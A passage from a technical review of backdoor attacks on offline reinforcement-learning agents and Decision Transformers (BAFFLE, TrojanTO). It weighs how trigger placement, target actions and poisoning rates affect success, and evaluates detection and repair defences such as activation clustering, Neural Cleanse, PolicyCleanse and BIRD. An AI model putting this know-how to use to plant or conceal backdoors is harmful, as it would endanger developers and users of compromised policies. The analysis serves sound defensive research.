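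Editing rewards can still change *which* recorded action the user gets. Another trajectory might contain a stumble in nearly the same state, with a return-to-go of 1. If the attacker raises a later reward in that trajectory by 14, the stumble's return-to-go becomes 15, and a user who asks for a return of 15 may get the stumble. This follows from how the network trains, but an experiment is needed to confirm it. Without a trigger in those records, the damage would also show up in ordinary tests.

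### What makes a backdoor take hold

*TrojanTO* (2025) studies action-level backdoors in Decision Transformers and two variants. The Graph Decision Transformer represents the relations between states, actions and returns as a graph, and the Decision ConvFormer replaces the transformer's attention mechanism with local filters. In the test, the trigger appears for a single step in each of 100 episodes, and an attack counts as successful only if every component of the action is within a fixed tolerance of the target.

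The researchers trained the backdoor on Walker2D and Hopper with several different rewards on the poisoned steps, and the success rate and clean performance followed much the same course each time. But the poisoned steps always had the target action as their label, so the network could learn it whatever the reward. The target was also an easy one, as the next results show. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker who rewrites the action can leave the reward alone, but the researchers did not test changing only the reward.

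*TrojanTO* concludes that earlier attacks built on reward manipulation are "largely ineffective" against these models. That conclusion doesn't follow for BAFFLE, which also rewrites the action, so the harmful action would be the label for a Decision Transformer trained on its records.

The choice of target action mattered a great deal. Each motor accepts a number from −1 to 1, and the success rates for six targets were:

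| Target action | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|
| Every motor at 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Every motor at −1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Every motor at 0 | 0.777 | 0.110 |
| Rising pattern (0, 0.1, 0.2, …) | 0.507 | 0.413 |
| Fixed random values | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Alternating 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.160 | 0.253 |

The researchers got these figures with a BAFFLE-style attack, not with TrojanTO. The attack altered 10 per cent of the trajectories, writing in the trigger, the target action and a reward of 4.

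A likely reason for the pattern is that an action at the limit needs no precision. Policies usually squash or clip their outputs to the permitted range, so the network only has to produce a large enough output in the right direction, whereas it can miss a central target on either side. The scoring rule makes central targets even harder to hit, because all the motors must be close enough at once. If each of Walker2D's six motors came close enough 69 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would do so only 11 per cent of the time. The trigger could therefore disturb a policy badly even when the success rate is only 0.110. The success rate doesn't measure that disturbance, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants the robot to fall.

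### Where the trigger sits, and what it looks like

The trigger overwrites three of the 17 state features, as in BAFFLE. With the rising pattern as the target, success depended heavily on which three:

| Features overwritten | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.915 | 0.880 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 0.480 | 0.569 |
| 10, 12, 16 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 1, 10, 14 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
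| All 17 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the simulator's usual order, counting from zero, features 1 to 3 are the tilt of the body and two joint angles, while 8 to 10 are velocities. But the set (1, 10, 14) also includes the tilt and failed almost completely, so there is no obvious rule. The researchers looked for one by measuring which features most affected the model's output. On Walker2D, the three most influential features and the three least influential both did worse than features picked at random. An attacker would have to find a good set of features by trial and error.

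The trigger's values mattered too. On features 8, 9 and 10, Gong and colleagues' median velocities scored 0.000 on both Half-Cheetah and Walker2D. Values the researchers chose by hand also scored 0.000 on Half-Cheetah, but scored 0.617 on Walker2D. Values found by optimisation did better on Half-Cheetah, at 0.557, but worse than the hand-chosen values on Walker2D, at 0.367.

The score of zero for BAFFLE's trigger values is weaker evidence against BAFFLE than it looks. The test again used the rising pattern as the target, and it added the trigger through TrojanTO's fine-tuning procedure, which normally uses ten trajectories, rather than by poisoning a dataset. A trigger of −100, 100 and 100 also scored zero in the same test. Those values are so far outside the normal range that the network almost certainly detected them. At least for that trigger, the difficulty was probably in learning to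 produce a precise action.

### An attack on a trained model

TrojanTO starts from a trained Decision Transformer. The attacker fine-tunes it on a few trajectories, then publishes the altered model for others to download. The attack has three parts.

*Trajectory filtering* keeps only long trajectories. A walking robot's short trajectories usually end in a fall, and fine-tuning on a few of them would spoil its normal gait. The filter was tested using a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and the share of normal performance retained. On Walker2D, this score was 0.401 with the shortest trajectories, 0.943 with random ones and 0.993 with the filter. On Half-Cheetah, the choice made no real difference. Its dataset has a million steps in 1,000 trajectories, so the trajectories are presumably all the same length.

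*Batch poisoning* makes two copies of each batch of training segments. One copy stays clean to maintain normal behaviour. In the other, the attacker writes the trigger into a single state and trains the model to output the target action there. This matches deployment, where the trigger appears in the newest state after a run of ordinary ones. If the attacker put the trigger in every state of a segment, the model would learn to react to a history that does not occur in deployment.

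*Alternating training* adjusts the trigger and the model in turn. The attacker first holds the model fixed and changes the trigger's values to bring the output closer to the target, then holds the trigger fixed and updates the model. After half the training budget, the attacker updates only the model. The average success rate fell from 0.719 to 0.507 without this alternation, and to 0.528 without batch poisoning.

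The attack uses ten trajectories, which *TrojanTO* describes as a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent. That figure is ten divided by 3,318, the average size of the six datasets in the study. The share is 0.8 per cent for Walker2D alone and 1.7 per cent for a robot arm in a kitchen. None of these is a poisoning rate in the sense used for BAFFLE, because only the attacker trains on the ten trajectories. The attacker fully controls the loss, the trigger and the number of updates, and can check that the backdoor works before releasing the model. Cleaning the original dataset would not remove the backdoor.

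The June 2025 preprint of *TrojanTO* is less clear about this than the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The preprint gives the attacker control of the training process "during the training or post-training phase", which could be read as including the original training, but its algorithm takes a pretrained model as input. The conference version's abstract calls the method a post-training attack. The main results are the same in both versions, so the change is in how the attack is described.

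### How well the attack worked

The main experiment covers three model types and six D4RL datasets: the three robots from the BAFFLE study, an ant-like robot in a maze, the kitchen arm, and a hand that turns a pen. These are averages over all of them, with clean performance as a share of the unaltered model's return:

| Target action | BAFFLE-style: success | BAFFLE-style: clean performance | TrojanTO: success | TrojanTO: clean performance |
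|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every motor at 1 | 0.862 | 0.757 | 0.979 | 0.929 |
| Rising pattern | 0.112 | 0.809 | 0.550 | 0.912 |
| Fixed random values | 0.133 | 0.809 | 0.629 | 0.901 |

Even when attackers controlled the training, they often failed to force a precise action. For the plain Decision Transformer on Hopper, the success rate was 1.000 when the target action set every motor to 1, but 0.020 for the rising pattern and 0.067 for the random values. More data didn't reliably help. Raising the number of trajectories on Hopper from 10 to 1,000 lowered the success rate for the rising pattern from 0.48 to 0.32, averaged over two model types.

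The choice of target may partly explain the low average for the rising pattern. The pen-turning hand has 24 action components. If the pattern continues in steps of 0.1, it passes 1 at the twelfth component, and the policy cannot produce the values from that point on. Every method scored 0.000 for this pattern on the pen-turning dataset with every model. Leaving that dataset out raises TrojanTO's average from 0.550 to 0.660.

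The backdoored models usually performed about as well as the originals when the trigger was absent. The one large drop was on the kitchen task, where the backdoored Decision Transformer kept only 45.5 per cent of the original model's return. A user who compared that return with the published score would notice the difference.

Because these models read recent history, a trigger shown for one step can have a longer effect. The researchers trained the backdoor to repeat the target action after the trigger had gone, and on Walker2D the combined score was still 0.973 when the action had to continue for 15 more steps. The effect can last only as long as the trigger remains in the model's history, which covered 20 steps in these experiments. In the BAFFLE study, the trigger had to stay in view for the policies to keep responding to it. Reading history could also allow triggers spread over several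 observations, as in an earlier attack on online agents that Gong and colleagues mention.

### What this implies for poisoned datasets

The BAFFLE-style runs are better evidence on dataset poisoning than TrojanTO's own results, because the attacker in those runs only altered data. Some of them worked very well for the easy target. On the pen task with the Decision Transformer, the attack's success rate was 0.937 and the model kept all of its clean performance. With the Graph Decision Transformer in the ant maze, the success rate was 0.920 and the model kept 99.8 per cent. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in these models with poisoned trajectories alone, at least when the poisoning rate is 10 per cent and the target action is at the limit.

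The Walker2D results are inconsistent. In the main results, the BAFFLE-style attack on the Decision Transformer has a success rate of 0.983 and a clean performance of 0.000. A comparison of poisoning rates gives what must be the same run with the two numbers swapped, and the Hopper and Half-Cheetah figures are swapped as well. The second version fits the results at other poisoning rates better, since success in that comparison rises from 0.000 to 1.000 as the rate goes from 10 to 90 per cent, while clean performance collapses. But in the test of target actions, which used a different trigger position, the success rate was 0.993 at the same 10 per cent. If the labels in the main results are swapped, the BAFFLE-style average for the easy target should be about 0.74 instead of 0.862. The pen and maze results are hardly affected, because both numbers are high.

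The victim model's training procedure is also somewhat unclear. The one detailed description of a BAFFLE-style run gives 20,000 training steps, while the study's standard setting is 100,000. The shorter run may have fine-tuned an already trained model on poisoned data. A developer who trains from scratch on the whole dataset could get a weaker or stronger backdoor.

These runs are not a full test of BAFFLE either, because they altered whole trajectories instead of scattered transitions. If every state in a poisoned trajectory contains the trigger, the model can recognise the trajectory from its history and may never learn to react to one trigger after 19 normal steps. Scattering the poisoned records would avoid much of this problem. At a 10 per cent rate, a 20-step segment would contain about two of them, which is closer to TrojanTO's batch poisoning. But the model would also learn to return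 to normal on the next step, because the following record usually shows a normal action. An attacker who wanted the effect to last would have to rewrite several actions after each trigger. All this is inference, but testing it would require only BAFFLE's existing datasets and a standard Decision Transformer.

A brief search turned up no study devoted to planting backdoors in Decision Transformers through data alone. In the closest work, *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) added random noise, without a trigger, to 30 per cent of the transitions in three robot datasets. The plain Decision Transformer held up better than most other offline methods, especially when only a tenth of the trajectories were available. This is no reason to expect it to resist a backdoor, because random errors partly cancel out, while poisoned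 records repeat the same action every time the trigger appears. Xu, Yang and colleagues also note that actions serve as the model's labels, so wrong actions, which a backdoor attacker would insert, affect its training directly.

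## Standard backdoor tests applied to the BAFFLE agents

Researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers before policies, and several defences developed for classifiers have become standard. Gong and colleagues tried four of them on their poisoned agents. Activation clustering and spectral signatures search the data for poisoned records. Neural Cleanse searches a trained network for a trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to overwrite the backdoor without finding it.

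### Finding poisoned images

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained network then gives a stickered stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same label, but for different reasons, so its internal signals for the two should differ. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses this expected difference to test for backdoors. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, feeds the training images back through it, and records the outputs of the last hidden layer, called activations. For each label, the defender compresses the activations to 10 numbers per image and splits the images into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.

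On handwritten digits with 10 per cent poison, the method correctly sorted 99.97 per cent of the images into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6 per cent correctly, so the method depends on what the network has learned.

K-means always returns two groups, even when the data are clean, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether the smaller group is poison. The simplest rule compares the groups' sizes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes usually split roughly in half, while poisoned classes split in proportion to the amount of poisoned data. They had more success with a slower check, which retrains the network without the suspect group and then uses the new network to classify that group. The new network classifies poisoned stop signs as stop signs, which shows that their labels in the dataset are false.

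The spectral signatures method (Tran, Li and Mądry, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 2018) uses the same activations but gives every record a score. For each label, the defender finds the direction in which the activations vary most. A record's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring records and retrains. The method needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned records, and it removes 1.5 times that bound.

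Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the average clean activation and the average poisoned activation are far enough apart:

distance² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share, and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. With 10 per cent poison, the condition requires the groups' averages to be at least 7.7σ apart. The method can also succeed when this condition fails, but the formula shows that the trigger has to move the activations a long way compared with the ordinary variation among records.

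### What happens without class labels

Both methods compare only records that share a label, which removes much of the ordinary variation. Speed-limit signs look alike, so a poisoned stop sign among them stands out. Walker2D has continuous actions instead of labels, and hardly any two records share the same action. Gong and colleagues describe putting all the inputs in a single pool.

In such a pool, the biggest difference between records may be unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the activations for left steps and right steps lie a distance g apart, with half the records in each group. This produces a variance of g²/4. Suppose also that the trigger shifts the activations of a tenth of the records by a distance d in another direction, which adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × d², or 0.09d². Spectral signatures score records along the direction with the larger variance, so they detect the trigger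 only if d is more than about 1.7 times g. Otherwise they score each record by whether it is a left or right step.

K-means has the same problem because it picks the split that removes the most variance. It would put left steps and right steps in separate groups of about equal size, so a size rule would flag neither. This mechanism is inferred, but it would explain why clustering scored zero on so many of the agents below.

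BAFFLE's robot triggers may add to the difficulty. They set velocities to median values, which moves a record towards the middle of the data, while the spectral signatures test looks for records far from the average. A network can still learn to amplify the difference between triggered and clean records. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering separates the two groups poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

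### How the tests scored

Gong and colleagues fed each poisoned agent a mixture of normal and triggered observations and recorded the activations of its penultimate layer. They reduced each input's activations to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and split the results into two clusters. They flagged a cluster as triggered if it held less than 35 per cent of the inputs. For spectral signatures, they set the limit at 1.2 times the true number of poisoned inputs, which favoured the defence because a real defender would not know that number.

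They ran each test five times and reported the average F1 score. It combines *precision*, the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger, with *recall*, the share of triggered inputs that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs contain the trigger, and a method flags 200 inputs, 60 of which are triggered. Its precision is 30 per cent, its recall is 60 per cent, and its F1 is 0.40. A perfect method would have an F1 of 1. Flagging all 1,000 inputs would give an F1 of 0.18, with a precision of 10 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent.

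Averaged over both methods and all nine algorithms, F1 was 0.12 on Hopper, 0.07 on Half-Cheetah, 0.21 on Walker2D and 0.34 on Carla-Lane. If one input in ten contained the trigger, as in the poisoned datasets, a defender on Hopper or Half-Cheetah would have scored higher by flagging every input.

### The visible patch on Carla-Lane

Gong and colleagues conclude from these averages that BAFFLE is hard to detect. The scores for individual agents are less favourable to the attacker. These are the F1 scores for activation clustering alone:

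| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| BCQ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BEAR | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| CQL | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| IQL | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| PLAS-P | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Offline SAC | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| TD3+BC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
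| *Average* | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

On Carla-Lane, clustering separated triggered from normal images perfectly for CQL and almost perfectly for IQL and TD3+BC. Gong and colleagues suggest that the white patch is easier to identify because it differs so much from the surrounding pixels.

Most failures on this task involve agents that had not learned to drive. Among the four competent drivers, clustering caught every triggered image for behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL, but none for BCQ. About half of the images it flagged for behaviour cloning were clean. Average F1 was about 0.66 for these four agents and 0.23 for the other five.

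The IQL driving policy had seemed the most resistant, but clustering found all of its triggered images, so the patch changed its activations. This fits the earlier suggestion that some driving policies learned the trigger and then recovered from the bad actions, but does not prove it, because a white square might also change an unpoisoned network's activations.

The differences between algorithms matter less to a defender than the averages imply, because the poison is in the dataset and a developer can use one algorithm to clean the data for another. A developer who wants to use BCQ could first train CQL on the same data, cluster its activations, delete the flagged records and train BCQ on the rest. On Carla-Lane this should have removed nearly all the poison, provided that clustering does as well on the training records as it did on the test mixture. On Walker2D, 98.7 per cent of the inputs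 in CQL's flagged cluster were triggered, and the cluster contained 70.0 per cent of all triggered inputs. This approach would have failed on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, where no agent scored above 0.33 with either method.

The developer would still have to know which agent's flags to trust. Chen and colleagues propose checking a suspect cluster of images by averaging them and looking at the result. For Carla-Lane, the average of a poisoned cluster should show a white square in one corner. For Walker2D, repeated velocity readings would reveal the poisoned data instead. Nobody appears to have tried either check on BAFFLE's data.

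### Removing records and changing the settings

A defender who plans to delete the flagged records should care more about recall than about F1. False alarms remove clean records, and the BAFFLE experiments suggest that losing a tenth of those does little harm, but missed records leave poison in the dataset. With CQL's recall of 70 per cent on Walker2D, about 30,000 of the 100,000 poisoned records would remain. They would make up just over 3 per cent of the cleaned dataset, which might still be enough for a backdoor. Gong and colleagues did not delete the flagged records and retrain, although retraining is the last step of Tran and colleagues' method.

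The 35 per cent limit is common. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a paper on medical images, uses it as a default to avoid raising an alarm in every clean class. But two of the clean classes in Chen and colleagues' tests split 30 to 70, so this limit would have wrongly flagged both. A higher limit would produce more false alarms, and a lower one might miss real poison. Gong and colleagues report only one setting.

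Using ten clusters instead of two might help with robots, because the phases of the stride could take up several clusters and the records with the trigger might form their own. Grouping records with similar actions before clustering would be a rough substitute for class labels. Both ideas are inferences and may not work, but *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual settings were often not the best ones for models of program code.

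The publication also does not give the share of triggered inputs in the mixture, which anyone repeating the tests will need. For behaviour cloning on Walker2D, clustering had a precision of 10.0 per cent and a recall of 78.9 per cent. If the flagged cluster never held more than 35 per cent of the inputs, these figures imply that at most 4.4 per cent of all inputs were triggered. Either the mixture contained much less poison than the training data, or the researchers did not apply the limit as described.

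The spectral results have a similar problem. When a method flags 1.2 times as many inputs as are triggered, its recall must be 1.2 times its precision. The Hopper results roughly follow this pattern, but CQL on Walker2D has a recall of 62.0 per cent, about 2.5 times its precision of 24.5 per cent. These discrepancies make the exact scores doubtful, but they don't account for a perfect score on one task or near-zero scores on another.

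### Searching the network for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, tests a finished classifier for backdoors using some clean, correctly labelled images and no poisoned records. It starts from the observation that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the label it targets. Making a classifier label any image "speed limit" normally requires large changes to the image, but if a small sticker triggers that label, a small change is enough.

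The defender therefore takes each label y in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network output y for almost any image. The search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, which specifies how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, to minimise

error(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the network f outputs y for the altered image. The second is the total size of the mask, weighted by λ.

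The last step looks for a label whose patch is unusually small. Suppose the patch sizes for five labels are 90, 100, 105, 110 and 15. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 85. The median of those distances is 10, which the method multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. The last label has an anomaly index of 85 / 14.8, or 5.7. The method treats any patch smaller than the median with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six backdoored classifiers scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2.

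Nearly every part of this procedure is a poor fit for the BAFFLE agents. A policy with continuous actions has no list of labels to search. BAFFLE also has no single target, because its harmful action depends on the state. The trigger may cause a kick in one posture and a backward lean in another. A search for a patch that always produces the same action could therefore miss a backdoor that works perfectly. Gong and colleagues attribute the poor results to this lack of a specific outcome.

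The tests are also weak when a trigger takes up much of the observation. Image triggers are easy to spot because they are tiny compared with the whole image. The patch on Carla-Lane covers 0.7 per cent of the pixels, but the trigger on Hopper covers three of 11 sensor readings, or 27 per cent of the observation. Even a patch covering all 11 readings would be less than four times as large, so the trigger's size can hardly stand out as an outlier.

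Neural Cleanse identified none of the nine poisoned agents on Hopper, none on Half-Cheetah, one on Walker2D and one on Carla-Lane. Gong and colleagues used default settings from an earlier study of classifiers and do not explain what they used in place of class labels. They also report no test on clean agents, so the two detections could be false alarms.

A version designed for control could drop the fixed target and search for a small change to the observation that lowers the return, whatever actions it causes. That would match BAFFLE's aim much better, but it would require a simulator or a reliable estimate of the return. Defences built for reinforcement learning use this kind of search.

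### Fine-tuning on clean records

Developers often train a downloaded policy further on their own data and might hope that this removes any backdoor. Gong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each poisoned agent on the original versions of the records that BAFFLE had replaced, which for Walker2D means 100,000 clean transitions. This gave fine-tuning a fair chance of removing the backdoor, because many of these transitions show a good action in the same state where the poisoned record had shown a bad one.

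The fine-tuning ran for 50,000 "epochs", a tenth of the original training. Here the term presumably means single updates, not the usual full passes through the data. The researchers then showed the trigger for one step in every 20. Compared with the same test before fine-tuning, average performance changed by 3.4 per cent on Hopper, 8.1 per cent on Half-Cheetah, −0.9 per cent on Walker2D and 1.2 per cent on Carla-Lane.

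On Half-Cheetah, this trigger schedule had cut the agents' performance by 23.4 per cent, so a full recovery would have needed a rise of about 31 per cent. If the losses and gains are measured on the same scale, fine-tuning recovered roughly a quarter of the loss on Half-Cheetah, a twentieth on Hopper and Carla-Lane, and none on Walker2D.

Work on classifiers offers an explanation. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) found neurons in backdoored face- and speech-recognition networks that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs. Training on clean records does not change a neuron that outputs zero for all of them, because the neuron has no effect on the error. Even where the same neurons respond to clean inputs, the clean records contain no evidence that the action taken under the trigger is wrong.

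Longer fine-tuning would face the same obstacle. At a common batch size of 256, 50,000 updates would already have used each of the 100,000 Walker2D records about 128 times. More updates might slowly weaken the backdoor as the shared weights drift, but training on clean data does not specifically push the weights in that direction. Further training on clean tasks also failed to remove the backdoor from Boisvert and colleagues' shopping agent.

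Liu and colleagues' own remedy, fine-pruning, deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest. Deletion alone cut the success rate of a speech backdoor from 77 to 13 per cent, and in some cases the combination cut a backdoor's success rate to zero while lowering accuracy by 0.4 per cent. Gong and colleagues did not try fine-pruning on their agents. It might work less well on them, because velocities near the median are common in clean data and the neurons that detect the trigger may rarely be inactive. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that fine-pruning removed a face-recognition backdoor from one network but not from another with different training settings, because clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons.

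Fine-tuning also assumes the developer has clean data for the same task. A developer with 100,000 trusted transitions could avoid the backdoor by training a new policy on those alone, though perhaps with a lower return. This is the obvious alternative to repairing a suspect policy, but Gong and colleagues do not report how well such a policy would perform.

### What the defender has to start with

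Activation clustering and spectral signatures work only if some of the inputs contain the trigger. Gong and colleagues supplied such inputs. A developer who has downloaded a poisoned dataset also has them, without knowing which they are, but one who has downloaded only a finished policy, as in the TrojanTO attack, does not. Clean observations never activate the backdoor, so the methods have nothing to separate. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) points out that both methods require the data on which the attacker's model was trained, whereas Neural Cleanse needs only the model and a few correctly labelled samples.

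Once a policy is running, its owner has another chance to detect a backdoor, because the trigger must appear in the observations when the attacker uses it. But the policy may act on the trigger before the owner detects it. A short burst of triggered observations can do most of the damage, so a detector that waits to collect a cluster of them would probably be too late.

A brief search found no later study that repeats these four tests on poisoned offline data, but one may exist. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), which proposes a defence for reinforcement-learning agents, argues that methods borrowed from supervised learning are often insufficient when they only look for anomalies in single observations. The BAFFLE results on the robots support that view, but the near-perfect scores on Carla-Lane are an exception, at least for a trigger as visible as a white square.

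## Finding or blocking a backdoor in a finished policy

A developer who downloads a finished policy has no training records to search for poison, but they can still run the policy and see whether some input makes its return collapse. Such a test can also catch backdoors that did not come from a dataset. For example, *Plan2Cleanse* mentions InfrectroRL, an attack that edits a trained policy's parameters without using any data.

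Some defences search for a trigger before deployment, while others clean the policy's observations or raise an alarm as it runs. In every experiment described below, the attacker controlled the victim's training, and none used a policy trained on a poisoned offline dataset. The claims below about BAFFLE and CS-GBA are therefore inferred from how the defences work.

### Playing against a suspect agent

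*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) looks for backdoors in policies for two-player games. It defends against BackdooRL, an attack whose trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The attacker trains the victim to imitate a winning policy in normal play and, after the trigger, a policy that fails as fast as possible. In one of the games, two simulated humanoids race to a goal, and the victim falls over when its opponent makes the odd movements that form the trigger.

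The defender has to be able to play against the agent and read its observations and rewards, but doesn't need its parameters or its value estimates. The defender trains a second policy to find moves that make the agent fail:

1. Fix the random seed of the game and freeze the suspect agent.
2. Let the search policy move for 10 steps against humanoids, or 40 against ant-like robots. At each step it earns the negative of the suspect's reward.
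3. Make the search policy stand still for 50 steps and add up the suspect's rewards.
4. Give the search policy a bonus if a humanoid falls over, or if an ant's total is abnormally low. Otherwise give it a penalty.
5. Update the search policy with PPO, a standard online algorithm, and play again.
6. Repeat the search with other random seeds, and flag the agent if any of them succeeds.

The 50-step wait is there because a triggered agent takes a while to fail. With shorter waits, the method found fewer backdoors.

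Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game, and the method classified all of them correctly. But a single search often failed. Its probability of finding a trigger within 2,000 training iterations was at least 11.6 per cent for ants and 36.6 per cent for humanoids. At the lower figure, a defender would need 38 searches with different seeds for a 99 per cent chance of finding a trigger, if the searches are independent. However, another test in the same paper found every backdoor with three seeds. The low figures probably come from harder variants of the attack, in which the triggered agent stands still or moves at random instead of failing on purpose.

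No search succeeded against a clean agent, though one could have, because an opponent can also learn to beat a clean agent with strange movements.

To repair a backdoored agent, Guo and colleagues take the episodes in which it failed, replace its actions with ones that earn more reward, and retrain it by behaviour cloning on a mixture of corrected and normal episodes. The repaired agents won more often than agents that were only fine-tuned, by at least 3 per cent in every game. In several games, the search finds moves that resemble the real trigger and cause a similar collapse.

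Guo and colleagues place BAFFLE outside their setting because its attacker writes the trigger into the observation and there is no opponent. A defender could replace the opponent with a program that edits the robot's sensor readings, and train that program in the same way. The long wait would suit Walker2D, where a robot that has fallen stays down. If Zhao and colleagues' rerun is right, the wait would not help on Half-Cheetah, where the robot recovered almost immediately from a 20-step trigger. The search would then have to keep the trigger on while measuring the return.

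### Recovering a trigger from the value network

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) looks for triggers in the observation itself. The defender needs the policy network, the value network that came with it, and a trigger-free copy of the environment.

Online attacks such as TrojDRL, by Kiourti and colleagues, plant a backdoor by paying the agent a very high false reward for the harmful action when the trigger is present. The value network is trained on those rewards, so it overestimates states that contain the trigger. BIRD therefore searches for a change Δ to the observation that raises the estimated value as much as possible:

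maximise over Δ: the average over states of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ))

For a backdoored policy, the search should find a change that resembles the trigger, and adding that change to the real environment should sharply reduce the return. A clean policy's value network was trained on true rewards, so the same search should find a change that helps the agent or has very little effect.

Many meaningless changes can also raise the value network's estimate. BIRD therefore penalises changes that cover many pixels or vary sharply between neighbours, because attackers usually use a small solid patch. It draws changes at random from an adjustable distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that score well, rather than following the value network's gradient. This makes it less likely to find noise that raises the estimate without affecting the policy's actions.

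The defender then runs the policy with and without the recovered change and computes

φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / largest possible difference in return

If returns in a game can differ by up to 300 points and Δ lowers the return from 298 to 8, φ is −290 / 300, or −0.97. BIRD flags a policy when φ is −0.9 or lower.

To remove the backdoor, the defender runs the policy on observations containing the recovered trigger, finds the 10 to 30 most active neurons, and sets their weights to zero. The defender then retrains the whole policy on true rewards, occasionally adding the recovered trigger to the observations. A penalty keeps the policy's actions on clean observations close to those of the original policy.

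Chen and colleagues tried this on Atari games, two-player games and a StarCraft team task. The table gives average scores for five backdoored policies per game, first without the trigger and then with the real trigger in every observation. The last row gives the share of games won.

| Game | Before any defence | After fine-tuning without the trigger | After BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 8 | 317 → 11 | 320 → 269 |
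| Space Invaders | 610 → 19 | 614 → 21 | 529 → 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 150 | 13,151 → 173 | 13,389 → 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 146 | 1,785 → 159 | 1,741 → 1,686 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% → 16.5% | 53.5% → 18.4% | 48.2% → 46.7% |

Fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoors, much as in Gong and colleagues' tests. BIRD removed most of the damage, and resetting the neurons was important to that result. In one version of the StarCraft task, with the trigger present, the team won 90.7 per cent of its games after the full procedure but only 6.7 per cent without the reset. The recovered trigger rarely matches the real one exactly, so retraining on it alone can leave the real trigger working.

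Detection was less uniform. Each task had five backdoored and five clean policies, and F1 was 1.000 on that StarCraft task, 0.909 on Qbert and 0.667 on You-Shall-Not-Pass. The Qbert score corresponds to one false alarm and no misses. Flagging all ten policies would also have scored 0.667, so the You-Shall-Not-Pass result is poor evidence that the test works on that game. Classifying policies by the size of the recovered trigger, the kind of measure Neural Cleanse uses, scored lower on all three tasks, with 0.571 on Qbert, 0.347 on StarCraft and 0.263 on You-Shall-Not-Pass.

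BIRD would probably have more trouble with policies trained on BAFFLE's data. Behaviour cloning and the Decision Transformer have no value network to search. In algorithms that do have one, BAFFLE changes the learned values only slightly, because the false reward is the 75th percentile of ordinary rewards rather than an extreme number. For example, if a walker earns 3.6 per step and γ is 0.99, a long walk has a Q-value of about 360. A false reward that is one point too high would make the triggered state's value only about 0.3 per cent higher than the clean state's.

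An offline value network can also greatly overestimate the value of observations unlike those in its dataset, a problem known as extrapolation error. A search for the observation with the highest estimated value may well find one of these observations instead of the trigger. If the policy then acts badly on it, φ falls and a clean policy looks backdoored. Conservative training may not prevent this, since CQL applies its penalty only at states in the dataset. Running BIRD on a few clean CQL policies would show how often these false alarms occur.

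### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy as it is and clean what it sees. They treat an observation with D numbers as a point in D-dimensional space. Normal observations vary a lot in some directions of this space and hardly at all in others, and the defence removes anything that points in the second sort of direction. The defender needs only a period of trigger-free operation and the ability to alter the policy's inputs:

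1. Run the policy for n clean episodes and take one observation from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers varies together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue equal to the variance along it.
4. Keep the d directions with the largest variance, which together form the "safe subspace".
5. During operation, replace each observation with the nearest point in that subspace before the policy sees it.

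Suppose a walker has two sensors, for the speed of its hip and its knee, and four clean observations are (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). The variance is 5 along the diagonal on which both speeds are equal, and 0 across it. With d = 1, the projection replaces both readings with their average. Here is what happens to three triggers when the true observation is (−1, −1):

| Attacker's change | Triggered observation | After projection |
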